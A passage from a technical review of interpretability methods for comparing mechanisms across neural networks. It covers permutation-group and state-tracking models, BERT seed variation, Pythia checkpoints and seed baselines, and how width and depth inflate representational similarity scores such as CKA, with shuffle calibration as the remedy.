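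Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to turn the explanations into proofs. They wrote programs that take a network's weights and an explanation, and return an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. Each program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the lead of the right answer's logit over the others. It then calculates how far the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones, and counts the questions on which the lead is larger than the possible error. The guaranteed accuracy is never above the true accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong, but a good explanation should give a high guarantee in less time than trying every question.

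The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% on all 100 networks trained on S5. The matrix explanation did not specify how ReLU multiplies the matrices, and Wu and colleagues report that they could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. Their own explanation gave an average guarantee of 50.4%, with close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. It took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every question.

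Their explanation starts from the fact that the standard representation's matrices shuffle five evenly spaced vectors in the same way as the permutations shuffle five objects. Each neuron belongs to a pair of these vectors and compares their positions along one fixed direction. Let h₁ to h₅ be the vectors' heights along that direction, and let g be the permutation that separates a candidate from the right answer. For vectors of length 1, their formula then reduces to

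logit = constant − (5/4) · Σ max(0, h_{g(i)} − h_i),

where the sum runs over the five objects. A wrong candidate moves at least one object to a greater height, provided that the heights all differ, and this lowers its logit. For the right candidate g moves nothing, so there is no penalty.

In this structure, each neuron is built from the entries of a group representation, as Chughtai and colleagues said, and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues said. Wu and colleagues prove that any function with both properties must have the form they describe. Each earlier account correctly described a property of single neurons but did not explain how the neurons combine.

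This algebra and the high guarantees did more to decide the dispute than the coset account's guarantee of 0%. Wu and colleagues warn that a guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, because the calculation may have been too pessimistic. The interventions were not decisive either, because Wu and colleagues got results in the same direction when they repeated them on a network that could not fit the coset account.

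Their account also explains why networks in the first paper learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The standard representation needs at least 5² = 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 10² = 100, most of a 128-neuron layer. Networks with a wider layer might therefore learn the second representation more often, though this is only a prediction.

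The explanation fitted 55 of the 100 networks, with an average guarantee of 91.7%, so the dispute is settled for only about half of them. In many of the other 45, either the direction varied between neurons or some pairs of vectors were missing.

Even so, Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained from 50 different seeds varied in how many group representations they learned and which ones. Transformers also learned fewer representations than the simpler networks, despite having more parameters. Testing on unfamiliar inputs cannot expose these differences, because the task has only 14,400 possible questions and fully trained networks answer essentially all of them correctly.

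### Tracking a sequence of permutations

A longer version of the task produces two mechanisms that are easier to tell apart. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to read sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects and output the order of the objects after each permutation. Most were copies of Pythia with 160 million parameters.

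Some models use what Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm, which multiplies neighbouring permutations in groups:

a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄).

Each layer doubles the number of consecutive permutations multiplied together, so after layer ℓ the activations at a position hold the product of the last 2^ℓ permutations. Seven layers are enough for a sequence of 100 permutations, because 2⁷ = 128.

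Other models use the parity-associative algorithm. They first work out whether the sequence amounts to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible orders. This only requires counting the odd permutations, so a few early layers can do it for a sequence of any length. The models then work out which of the remaining orders is correct by combining groups of permutations, as in the associative algorithm.

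Li and colleagues distinguished the two in four ways:

- **Patching.** They changed the first permutation in a sequence, then restored the original activations at one layer for every position up to a chosen point. In both kinds of model, the deeper the layer, the longer the stretch they had to restore to bring back the original answer, because the information had already moved towards the end. In parity-associative models, restoring a stretch of intermediate length brought back everything except the parity, which had reached the final position earlier.
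- **Probes.** They trained simple classifiers to read the parity from the activations. This worked from an early layer in parity-associative models, and only at the last layer or not at all in associative ones.
- **Attention.** Parity-associative models had early heads that attended mainly to odd permutations. With three objects, the clearest such head did so at 90.1% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3.3% for the highest-scoring head in an associative model.
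- **Errors.** Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to some length, usually close to the training length, and then failed abruptly. Associative models lost the parity and the full order at the same length, while parity-associative models lost the full order first.

Patching and probing always sorted the models the same way. They also gave evidence against two other candidates, a step-by-step simulation and a method that handles the entire sequence at once in a fixed number of layers. Li and colleagues caution that a model may still do something more complicated than either of the two remaining algorithms, because the signs they looked for are "necessary, but not sufficient".

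Changing only the order of the training data could alter which mechanism a model learned. Architecture and starting weights also mattered. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two mechanisms, whereas Pythia models mostly became associative if they had been pretrained on text and parity-associative if they started from random weights. First training a model to predict parity made it parity-associative, even if it was a pretrained Pythia model.

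Size had little effect, whereas a width boundary separates Clock from Pizza. This finding is less certain than the description of the mechanisms. Li and colleagues classified the models in these comparisons by their errors at different lengths after 10,000 training steps and did not repeat the full internal analysis.

### A hundred copies of BERT

Models trained on ordinary language also differ in how they work. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial values of the small classifier on top.

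On the standard test, MNLI, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples, so they made mostly the same mistakes.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such swaps, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Across the whole category of pairs on which the word-overlap shortcut fails, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%.

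Every copy still scored at least 93% on the pairs for which the same shortcut gives the right answer, so a general tendency to answer "no" does not explain why some copies did better. But even the best copies had not learned syntax in general, since no copy scored above 4% when the first sentence was in the passive voice.

The seed clearly caused the difference, since nothing else varied, but it is less certain how the copies differ internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) divides them into a group that uses syntax and a group that largely ignores word order. It cites work by Juneja and colleagues that found nearly the same two groups in separate low-loss regions of parameter space. That supports a real internal difference, but the scores do not split cleanly into two groups. Their standard deviation across the whole category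 was 12 points, much less than it would be if most copies scored near 5% or 55%. Many copies may combine the shortcut with some sensitivity to syntax.

### Linear and hierarchical rules

Equally accurate networks differ more sharply when researchers design the training sentences to fit two rules equally well. To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a model can move the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or the auxiliary of the main clause (the hierarchical rule). Both rules move "does" in this sentence, but they give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the hierarchical rule gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

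Researchers first assumed that a network's architecture determined which rule it learned. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) describes earlier experiments in which recurrent networks showed a clear bias toward the linear rule, and concludes that transformers also generalize linearly. Later studies found that transformers can switch to the hierarchical rule if trained for long enough. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) extended the comparison to five tasks and found that the two rules can coexist in one network and compete during training.

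Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, showed that the training data can influence which rule a network learns. They trained six-layer transformers with 50 seeds on the ambiguous questions and on a second task, which was only to copy a statement. Copying does not show which verb to move, so the questions stayed ambiguous. But the copied statements could contain centre-embedded clauses, which interrupt the main clause, as "who doesn't sing" does above.

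Every model reached 100% on new sentences of the ambiguous kind. Without centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 seeds produced a model that learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured that rule. Qin and colleagues suggest that centre-embedded clauses make it inefficient to predict a verb from the words just before it, so models do better by tracking the sentence's structure. A second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, gave a similar result. With 5% centre-embedded sentences, models from most seeds did worse than chance on one kind of unambiguous sentence. As the share rose to 50%, most came to succeed on both kinds.

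With a mixture of statements, the result also depended on the seed. Some runs settled on one rule and ended at either 100% or 0% on the unambiguous questions. Others kept swinging between high and low accuracy on those questions during training, while their accuracy on ambiguous questions stayed constant. A small and a large model compared at a single checkpoint could therefore appear to use different rules only because they were at different points in the swing. Models trained on few distinct sentence structures tended to memorise them and learned neither rule.

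### Which cases can test a tool

To test a tool for comparing mechanisms, a researcher needs some pairs of networks known to share a mechanism and others known to use different ones. It is certain which of Sun and Toneva's hand-written transformers share a mechanism, but these transformers may be easier to compare than trained networks.

Among trained networks, the stable runs on ambiguous questions give the clearest answers. A run that scores 100% on the unambiguous questions behaves as the hierarchical rule requires, and one that scores 0% behaves as the linear rule requires. A tool that reports the same rule for both has missed a change. The scores don't measure circuits, though, so two hierarchical runs may not match head by head. Qin and colleagues used one model size per task, so testing the effect of scale would require training larger models and steering each towards a chosen rule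 through its data.

The state-tracking models are nearly as good, and they already come in several sizes. A researcher can steer a small and a large model towards the same mechanism or different ones, then check them by patching and probing. But if a tool's result conflicted with the label for a model's mechanism, the label might be wrong, because the evidence behind it is not sufficient to establish which mechanism the model uses.

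The permutation networks are more useful for detecting false alarms. Two networks with high guarantees and the same group representations share a well-understood mechanism. Wu and colleagues often found several neurons performing the function of one, so the only difference between two such networks can be the number of copies.

The BERT copies are the least suitable. A tool's scores should be related in some way to accuracy on HANS, but nobody knows what verdict the tool should give for a copy with 30% accuracy.

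## Setting up a comparison between a small and a large model

Nobody knows in advance whether a small and a large ordinary language model use the same mechanism, unlike with most of the networks described so far. The result of a comparison then depends heavily on choices researchers make before running any tool: which models, inputs, layers and stages of training to compare, and how large a difference must be to count.

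### Check how closely the outputs match

Equal accuracy is the weakest form of behavioural match, because two models can be equally accurate and still miss different questions. Suppose each model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. If they miss the same 100 questions, they agree on correctness for all 1,000. If they have no errors in common, they differ on 200 and agree on only 800. If their errors were unrelated, the expected agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so an observed agreement of 82% is no better than chance.

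Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the example, 82% agreement gives κ = 0, 91% gives κ = 0.5, and 100% gives κ = 1. At 91% agreement, the models share 55 of the 100 errors each makes. It also matters which wrong answers they give, because two models can miss the same multiple-choice question by picking different options. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a shared mechanism than shared correct answers, since every method that works gives the correct answer.

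Output probabilities can reveal differences that the final answers hide. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compare two models' probabilities p and q for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) · log(p(s)/q(s)),

where the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. A correlation is less strict. Two models that know only how common each word is, one of them more confident than the other, would correlate almost perfectly despite giving different probabilities.

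The comparison should also include inputs unlike the training data, since the hundred BERT copies looked alike until McCoy and colleagues tried such inputs.

Sometimes the small and large models don't perform equally well on the task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters had at least 92.9% accuracy, but the model with 70 million parameters had only 30% to 67%. An internal difference between that model and the others may only show that it can't do the task. Two models that both score at chance level aren't useful to compare either, because neither has a mechanism for the task.

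### Choose models that differ in size and little else

If two models differ in training text as well as size, any internal difference could come from the text. The models should also share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Otherwise, their activations don't line up token by token and the KL divergence can't be calculated.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents a suite of models built for this kind of comparison. The models come in eight sizes, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of English text in the same order. Each has 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved before training, at ten early steps from 1 to 512, and at every thousandth step up to 143,000. The table gives the main settings, including the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and the number of runs with different seeds.

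| Model | Parameters outside the embeddings | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Learning rate | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19 million | 6 | 512 | 8 | 0.00100 | 10 |
| 160M | 85 million | 12 | 768 | 12 | 0.00060 | 10 |
| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 0.00030 | 10 |
| 1B | 806 million | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 0.00030 | 1 |
| 1.4B | 1.2 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 0.00020 | 1 |
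| 2.8B | 2.5 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 0.00016 | 1 |
| 6.9B | 6.4 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 0.00012 | 1 |
| 12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 0.00012 | 1 |

Biderman and colleagues recommend measuring a model's size by its parameters outside the embeddings. The 410M model has 16 times as many of these as the 70M model, although going by their names it is only about six times as large.

Width and depth don't always grow together. The 1B model is twice as wide as the 410M model but has eight fewer layers. To vary width while keeping the numbers of layers and heads fixed, a researcher can compare 410M with 1.4B, or 2.8B with 6.9B. The larger model in each pair was trained with a lower learning rate, so width isn't the only difference. The suite also has 14M and 31M models, which have six layers like the 70M model and widths of 128 and 256.

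Published checkpoints are sometimes wrong. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that the file for step 116,000 of Pythia-1B comes from a different run. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) leaves out Pythia-2.8B because its checkpoints may not match the order of its training data. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) identifies 10 of 40 checkpoints of BLOOM, another open family, as duplicates. Researchers can find duplicates by comparing files, and can find a checkpoint from the wrong run by checking whether its parameters are close to those of the checkpoints just before and after it.

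Pythia is also old, and its smaller models fail at many tasks. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) excludes those below 410M parameters for this reason, and also uses OLMo-2, a newer family with checkpoints for models of 1B, 7B and 13B parameters. Newer suites tend to have few early checkpoints. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) needed checkpoints around step 1,000 for *Learning to Read Out* and rejected nine suites other than Pythia and OLMo-2. For example, OLMo-3 has none between step 0 and step 1,000 in its main training stage, and SmolLM3 has one every 40,000 steps. Pythia is still the practical choice for comparisons that need several sizes, several seeds and early checkpoints.

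### Measure the seed baseline at both sizes

The extra seeds come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which added nine models at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M, for 50 runs including the originals. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but models of the same size agreed on individual multiple-choice answers with a κ of only about 0.5. A small and a large model with a κ of 0.5 therefore agree about as much as two models that differ only in their seed.

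The team also divided each run into five states, based on statistics of the parameters such as their average size and spread. The 14M models entered the third state at around step 38,000, with a spread of 3,500 steps between seeds. The 31M models entered it at 42,000, a gap little bigger than the spread, so it may be chance. The 70M models entered it at 28,000, and this gap of 10,000 steps is about three times the spread. At 410M, the spread was 24,100 steps even without the two most unusual seeds, so a gap of 10,000 steps from that size would mean nothing. (The team fitted the states separately at each size, so the third state of a small model may not correspond to that of a large one.)

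A baseline measured on small models therefore can't be used for large ones. The baseline also changes during training. Fehlauer and colleagues compared five seeds at each model size and found that the models' output probabilities became more alike until about step 256, diverged sharply until about step 2,000, and then slowly converged again. The larger models converged faster in this last phase, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

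Using a single seed for each model size is risky because that run may be atypical. Two of the ten Pythia 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden jumps in loss and unusually low final accuracy. *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares five sizes using only seed 3, so its largest Pythia model is one of these two runs.

With ten seeds at each size, a researcher can apply a tool to 45 pairs of small models, 45 pairs of large models and 100 mixed pairs. If size matters, the models in mixed pairs should differ more than those in same-size pairs. Each model appears in many pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. The test therefore has to shuffle the labels "small" and "large" among the 20 models and count how often the shuffled labels produce a gap at least as large. With ten small models and one large one, there are only 11 ways to assign the labels, so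 even the most extreme result would occur by chance 1 time in 11.

Pythia has no extra seeds above 410M parameters, which is a serious problem for estimating how much larger models vary by chance. Biderman and colleagues also trained a second copy of each model on the data with near-duplicate documents removed. The difference between the two copies gives a rough idea of how much models of that size vary, but it mixes the effect of the data with that of chance.

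### Line up the layers and the checkpoints

The simplest way to match layers between models is by relative depth, which pairs layer 12 of 24 in Pythia-410M with layer 8 of 16 in Pythia-1B. A researcher can fix this rule in advance, but it assumes that each step of the computation stays at the same relative depth. Trott's results suggest otherwise, since the heads he tracked could change layers when only the random seed changed.

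The alternative is to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keep the best match. For these two models that means 384 pairs, and searching more pairs raises the best score even if the models are no more alike. Researchers can at least choose the match on half the inputs and measure it on the other half, as He, Shen and colleagues did when they searched over checkpoints. Researchers should also run the same search between seeds. Relative depth is a sensible choice for the main result, with the best match reported beside it, because a large gap between the two scores suggests that the computation has moved to a different relative depth.

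There are three common ways to pair checkpoints:

- Equal tokens is the easiest in Pythia, since the same step number means that both models have read the same text, but the larger model will usually have a lower loss.
- Equal compute pairs models that took the same amount of calculation to train, which is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. Since the 410M model is 16 times as large as the 70M model, its checkpoint near step 9,000 would match the finished 70M model.
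- Equal loss pairs models that predict text equally well, which helps to separate the effect of size from that of ability.

The last two usually compare a finished small model with an unfinished large one. *EvoLM* (2025) cautions against this, because a checkpoint from the middle of a long run understates what a model can do after a complete run on the same number of tokens. To find out whether an explanation holds for a finished large model, researchers should compare two finished models and use equal loss as a second check.

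Another problem with early checkpoints is that a model's outputs can lag behind its internal activations. To get the logit for a token, a language model multiplies the final activations by a list of weights for that token. These lists form the readout, which also changes during training. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 gives "is" a higher logit than "are". When He, Shen and colleagues applied the finished model's readout to the same activations, "are" got the higher logit.

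In one study, Pythia's readout reorganised mostly between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. The study also compared three 31M models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. A higher rate closed the gap between activations and outputs sooner, with little effect on the final loss. Learning rates in Pythia vary about eightfold between sizes, so two sizes could seem to learn a skill at different times because their readouts developed at different speeds. A classifier trained directly on the activations avoids this problem.

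### Why the weights can't be lined up directly

For two networks of the same size, researchers can also compare the parameters themselves. They mix the two sets of parameters θ_A and θ_B in varying proportions,

θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ_A + t · θ_B,

and measure the loss as t goes from 0 to 1. If the loss stays low all the way, the networks have linear mode connectivity. If it rises in between, the rise is called a barrier, and some researchers take it as a sign that the networks work differently.

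The formula needs every parameter in one network to have a counterpart in the other. Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M have different numbers of parameters, so their parameters can't be averaged this way. Even networks of the same size may have the same neurons in a different order, which can create a barrier between them although their mechanisms are identical.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) converts a narrow transformer into a wider one that computes the same function, then interpolates between the converted network and another wide one. The test used image models of different widths. Comparing models of different depths would also require inserting layers that add nothing to the residual stream and choosing where to put them. A low loss barrier after conversion is evidence that the models are alike, but a high one may only mean that they were poorly aligned.

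### Include pairs with a known answer

The pairs with known mechanisms that researchers use to test a tool should differ in size about as much as the models under study.

A pair of models that share a mechanism is easy to build from a trained network by replacing each neuron in its MLPs with two copies that have the same incoming weights and half the outgoing weights. The new network has twice as many MLP neurons and gives exactly the same outputs, so a tool that reports a changed mechanism has produced a false positive. This is an easy test, though, because a wide network trained from scratch won't consist of exact copies. The state-tracking models from Li and colleagues are a harder test, and can also provide pairs with different mechanisms.

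Testing a tool on a few model pairs can reveal that it is bad but can't establish that it is reliable. A tool that makes no errors on ten independent pairs could still have a true error rate as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

Researchers should also run the tool on cases where there is nothing to find. He, Shen and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on activations from the untrained network, on random numbers and on the words of the prompt alone. If a classifier does as well on these as on the trained network's activations, its success is not evidence of what the network learned.

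### Write down what would count as a change

With so many choices to make, researchers can settle on the version that shows a change. For instance, He, Wu and colleagues' count of attention heads depended on the threshold they chose. It is safest to fix the task, inputs, layers, checkpoints and thresholds before seeing any results. He, Shen and colleagues chose their checkpoints before fitting anything to them. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026), which predicts how much ability models lose when compressed, records when each prediction was fixed.

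For the state-tracking models, a rule could test whether a classifier can read the parity from the first third of the layers with at least 90% accuracy. The mechanism counts as changed if the classifier reaches that accuracy in at least nine of ten large models and at most one of ten small ones. It counts as unchanged if the two totals differ by no more than one, and any other result is inconclusive. Without that third outcome, a result of six large models and three small ones would have to count as changed or unchanged, even though it isn't good evidence for either.

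## Representational similarity scores and how width and depth inflate them

To calculate a representational similarity score for two layers, researchers run the same n inputs through both models and record the activations in two tables, X (n × dx) and Y (n × dy), with one row per input and one column per neuron. The columns of X have no natural pairing with those of Y, so every score has to ignore some differences between the tables, and the choice of which differences to ignore determines which errors the score makes.

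### What each score ignores

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds further pairs in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average of these correlations. It doesn't change under any invertible linear map, which is a mixing and stretching of the activations that a later layer could undo. This is useful for comparing networks of different sizes, because a larger model can spread the same quantities over more neurons, or use more neurons for one of them, without computing anything different.

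CCA is uninformative when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. With 1,000 sentences and 4,096 neurons, some weighted sum of the neurons' activations can usually reproduce any list of 1,000 numbers, so CCA finds perfect matches whatever the network computes. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) prove in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that every score with CCA's invariance has this problem. They also object that CCA ignores how much the activations vary in each direction, so two networks that match only in their largest principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) can score the same as two that match only in their smallest. SVCCA tries to fix this second problem by discarding the small components before running CCA, and PWCCA tries to fix it by giving more weight to the correlations that account for more of the activations.

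Kornblith and colleagues recommend centred kernel alignment, or CKA. After subtracting each column's average, its linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of a table's entries. The numerator compares every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other. It also equals a comparison between two n × n tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which record how similar each model's activations are for every pair of inputs. CKA is therefore high when the two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by one number doesn't change it, but stretching some directions more than others does.

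A wide network made by duplicating every neuron passes this test with a CKA of 1, because duplication only doubles XXᵀ. Uneven duplication can lower CKA. Suppose a small network has two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and a large network has four copies of the first and one of the second. CKA is then 5/√34, or about 0.86, and with a hundred copies of the first it falls to 0.71, while CCA remains 1. The large network computes nothing new, so treating the lower CKA as a sign of a changed mechanism would be a false positive.

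CKA also misses changes in quantities that account for little of the variance. If two networks share a quantity that accounts for 99% of the variance, and each network's remaining 1% carries a quantity unrelated to the other's, CKA is about 0.9999. The average CCA correlation is only 0.5, because one of the two quantities has no match. This matters for cases like the Clock network, where the dispute was about less than 1% of the first layer's variance.

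The Procrustes distance has the same invariances as CKA once both tables are scaled to the same overall size. It measures the gap that remains after one table is rotated or reflected to fit the other as closely as possible. The narrower table can be padded with columns of zeros. In the example with 1% unrelated variance, the squared Procrustes distance is 1% of its maximum, while one minus the CKA score is about 0.01%. Procrustes is therefore less dominated by the largest components.

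Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares models using only the distances between inputs. For each model, researchers calculate the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs. They then rank the pairs from closest to furthest and correlate the two models' rankings. Two networks still get a perfect score if one stretches all the large distances but keeps the order the same. The score also depends on how distance is defined. Many researchers use one minus the correlation between two inputs' activations, which can change when the activations are rotated.

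Nearest-neighbour overlap discards even the ranking of distant pairs. It takes each input's k nearest neighbours in both models and reports the average fraction they have in common:

overlap = average over inputs of (number of shared neighbours) / k.

The usual choice is k = 10. Distortions that would lower CKA don't affect this score if each input keeps the same neighbours. The score can still falsely suggest a change of mechanism in a rescaled network, because uneven duplication changes the distances between inputs, and finer precision can reorder inputs that were almost equally close. It can also miss a change in how a model uses these neighbourhoods, because it only measures the layer's activations, not the operations that follow.

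### The width confound

Two unrelated layers can score 0.5, so that score alone is not evidence of moderate similarity. To see why, we can fill X and Y with independent standard Gaussian values and leave out the centring to keep the calculation short.

Each entry of XᵀY is a sum of n products of unrelated numbers. These sums average zero, but their squares average n. The numerator adds up the squares of all dx · dy entries, so it is about n · dx · dy rather than zero.

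For the denominator, XᵀX has dx diagonal entries of about n each, with squares of about n². It also has roughly dx² entries off the diagonal, with squares that average n. Together these give

‖XᵀX‖² ≈ n² · dx + n · dx² = n · dx · (n + dx),

and likewise for Y. Dividing gives

CKA ≈ √(dx · dy) / √((n + dx)(n + dy)).

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote the same formula with n + 1 in place of n.

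Two unrelated layers as wide as those of Pythia-70M (512 neurons) and Pythia-6.9B (4,096) would have a CKA of about 0.52 when compared on 1,000 inputs. The CKA would fall to 0.12 with 10,000 inputs, and bringing it below 0.01 would take over 140,000.

This also distorts the seed baseline. With 1,000 inputs, the formula gives 0.34 for two unrelated layers of width 512, 0.80 for two of width 4,096, and 0.52 for one of each. A researcher who compares the mixed pair with pairs of large models sees a drop that comes only from width and may mistake it for a change of mechanism. If the comparison is with pairs of small models, the large model's extra width raises the mixed pair's score, which can hide a real change.

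Width also inflates CKA when two layers really are similar. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that if two layers share a fixed part of their signal, their measured CKA approaches 1 as they get wider and the number of inputs stays the same. In their setup, with 1,000 inputs, a true CKA of 0.25 would be measured as about 0.50 at width 512 and 0.85 at width 4,096.

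The formula assumes that the activations vary equally in all directions, which trained layers rarely do. The same calculation works for unequal variances if an effective width replaces the number of neurons:

effective width = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances),

with one variance for each principal component. If one component holds 90% of the variance, the effective width is below 1.3 however many neurons the layer has, and the inflation almost disappears. The figures above are therefore closer to a worst case than to a prediction for Pythia, and it is better to measure the inflation than to calculate it from the width. When Gröger and colleagues did so for pairs of pretrained image models, using 1,024 images each time, the inflation rose with the combined width of the pair (a correlation of 0.88).

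The table shows how width affected the other scores in their tests on unrelated random activations.

| Score | Differences it ignores | Unrelated activations, as width grows |
|---|---|---|
| Average CCA | any invertible linear map | rises until the width is near the number of inputs, then falls |
| Linear CKA | rotation and overall scale | rises towards 1 |
| Procrustes similarity | rotation and, after normalising, overall scale | rises |
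| RSA | anything that keeps the order of the distances | stays near 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | anything that keeps each input's neighbours | stays at about k/(n − 1) |

Nearest-neighbour overlap avoids most of this inflation because its chance level depends on k, the number of neighbours compared, which the researcher chooses. With k = 10 and 1,000 inputs, chance overlap is about 0.01 at any width.

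### The depth confound

Gröger and colleagues put a limit on how much a search for the best-matching layers can raise the score. If each chance score between unrelated layers has mean μ and a spread of about σ, and there are M pairs of layers, the expected maximum is at most

μ + C · σ · √(log M),

where C is a constant. This is an upper bound, but for independent Gaussian scores the maximum really does grow at about this rate.

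Two copies of Pythia-70M have 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of layers, and two copies of Pythia-6.9B have 32 × 32 = 1,024. If the scores were independent, the highest of 36 scores would be about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,024 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so there are fewer independent comparisons and the gap is smaller.

Depth inflates the score slowly, because its effect grows with the square root of a logarithm, and the effect is small when σ is small. Width inflates scores more in most comparisons, because it raises the mean for every pair of layers. Deeper models are usually wider too, so the two effects tend to add up. Both make unrelated layers look alike, which leads to missed changes of mechanism.

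### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by working out what score the same two models would get if their activations had nothing to do with each other. For one pair of layers, the procedure is:

1. Calculate the score in the usual way.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table, so that one model's activations for a sentence line up with the other model's activations for a random sentence. Calculate the score again, and repeat this at least 200 times.
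3. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in order and find the threshold τ below which about 95% of them lie. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of the 201 scores.
4. Set the calibrated score to zero if the real score s is no higher than τ. Otherwise, calculate (s − τ)/(1 − τ).

Shuffling preserves each model's width and the variance of its activations, and breaks only the link between the models. A raw CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52 becomes 0.08/0.48, or 0.17, while a score of 1 stays at 1. In the earlier example with a true CKA of 0.25, the raw scores of 0.50 and 0.85 have thresholds close to 0.34 and 0.80, so both become about 0.25.

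When the reported score is the best match over all layers, each shuffle has to repeat the whole search. The researcher applies one shuffled order to every layer of the second model, calculates all the scores and records the highest. The threshold comes from these highest scores. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then picking the best score isn't enough. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, the score picked this way still rose with depth.

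The method assumes that any input could be swapped with any other. Tokens from the same document resemble one another, which breaks this assumption, so token-by-token comparisons of language models need a shuffle that respects document structure, such as one that moves whole blocks of text. Shuffling adds little computation. With 200 shuffles, linear CKA took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on a graphics card from 2017.

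### What calibration left standing

Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 that representations in image and language models become more alike as the models improve. Gröger and colleagues repeated the measurement on 204 pairs of models, using 1,024 captioned images and taking the best match over all layers. The ratio of width to the number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, so some pairs were well inside the range where CKA is unreliable.

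Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes, measured on a smaller set of models, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 10, it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the trend in the global scores largely disappears. Some correlation remains, but 0.45 is much weaker evidence of a trend than 0.86, and the calibrated scores they plot don't rise steadily with model size. The result for neighbours is more robust, since it held for three versions of the score and for neighbourhoods of 10 to 100 inputs.

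They also tried a version of CKA that responds only to very short distances. Its raw scores were close to 1 and its calibrated scores close to zero. The models matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how close together those neighbours were.

Calibration removed a trend, but it didn't show that the models were unrelated. All 204 pairs stayed above chance at the 5% level, on global and local scores alike. That is a low bar, because two models that process the same sentences in different ways will still tend to give similar activations to similar sentences. Shuffling destroys this kind of agreement along with every other kind, so a calibrated score includes it. (Gröger and colleagues mention a separate correction, by Cui and colleagues, for similarity that comes from the inputs.)

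A calibrated score above zero between a small and a large model therefore rules out only the crudest kind of missed change, in which unrelated layers are mistaken for similar ones. A researcher still needs the seed baseline to conclude anything about scale.

### Removing the bias from the formula

CKA can also be corrected directly. Most of the inflation comes from the diagonals of XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which compare each input with itself. These entries are large in any wide layer, and they align between models regardless of what the models compute. Debiased CKA sets them to zero and adjusts the remaining terms. The result can be slightly negative because chance-level scores now fall on both sides of zero.

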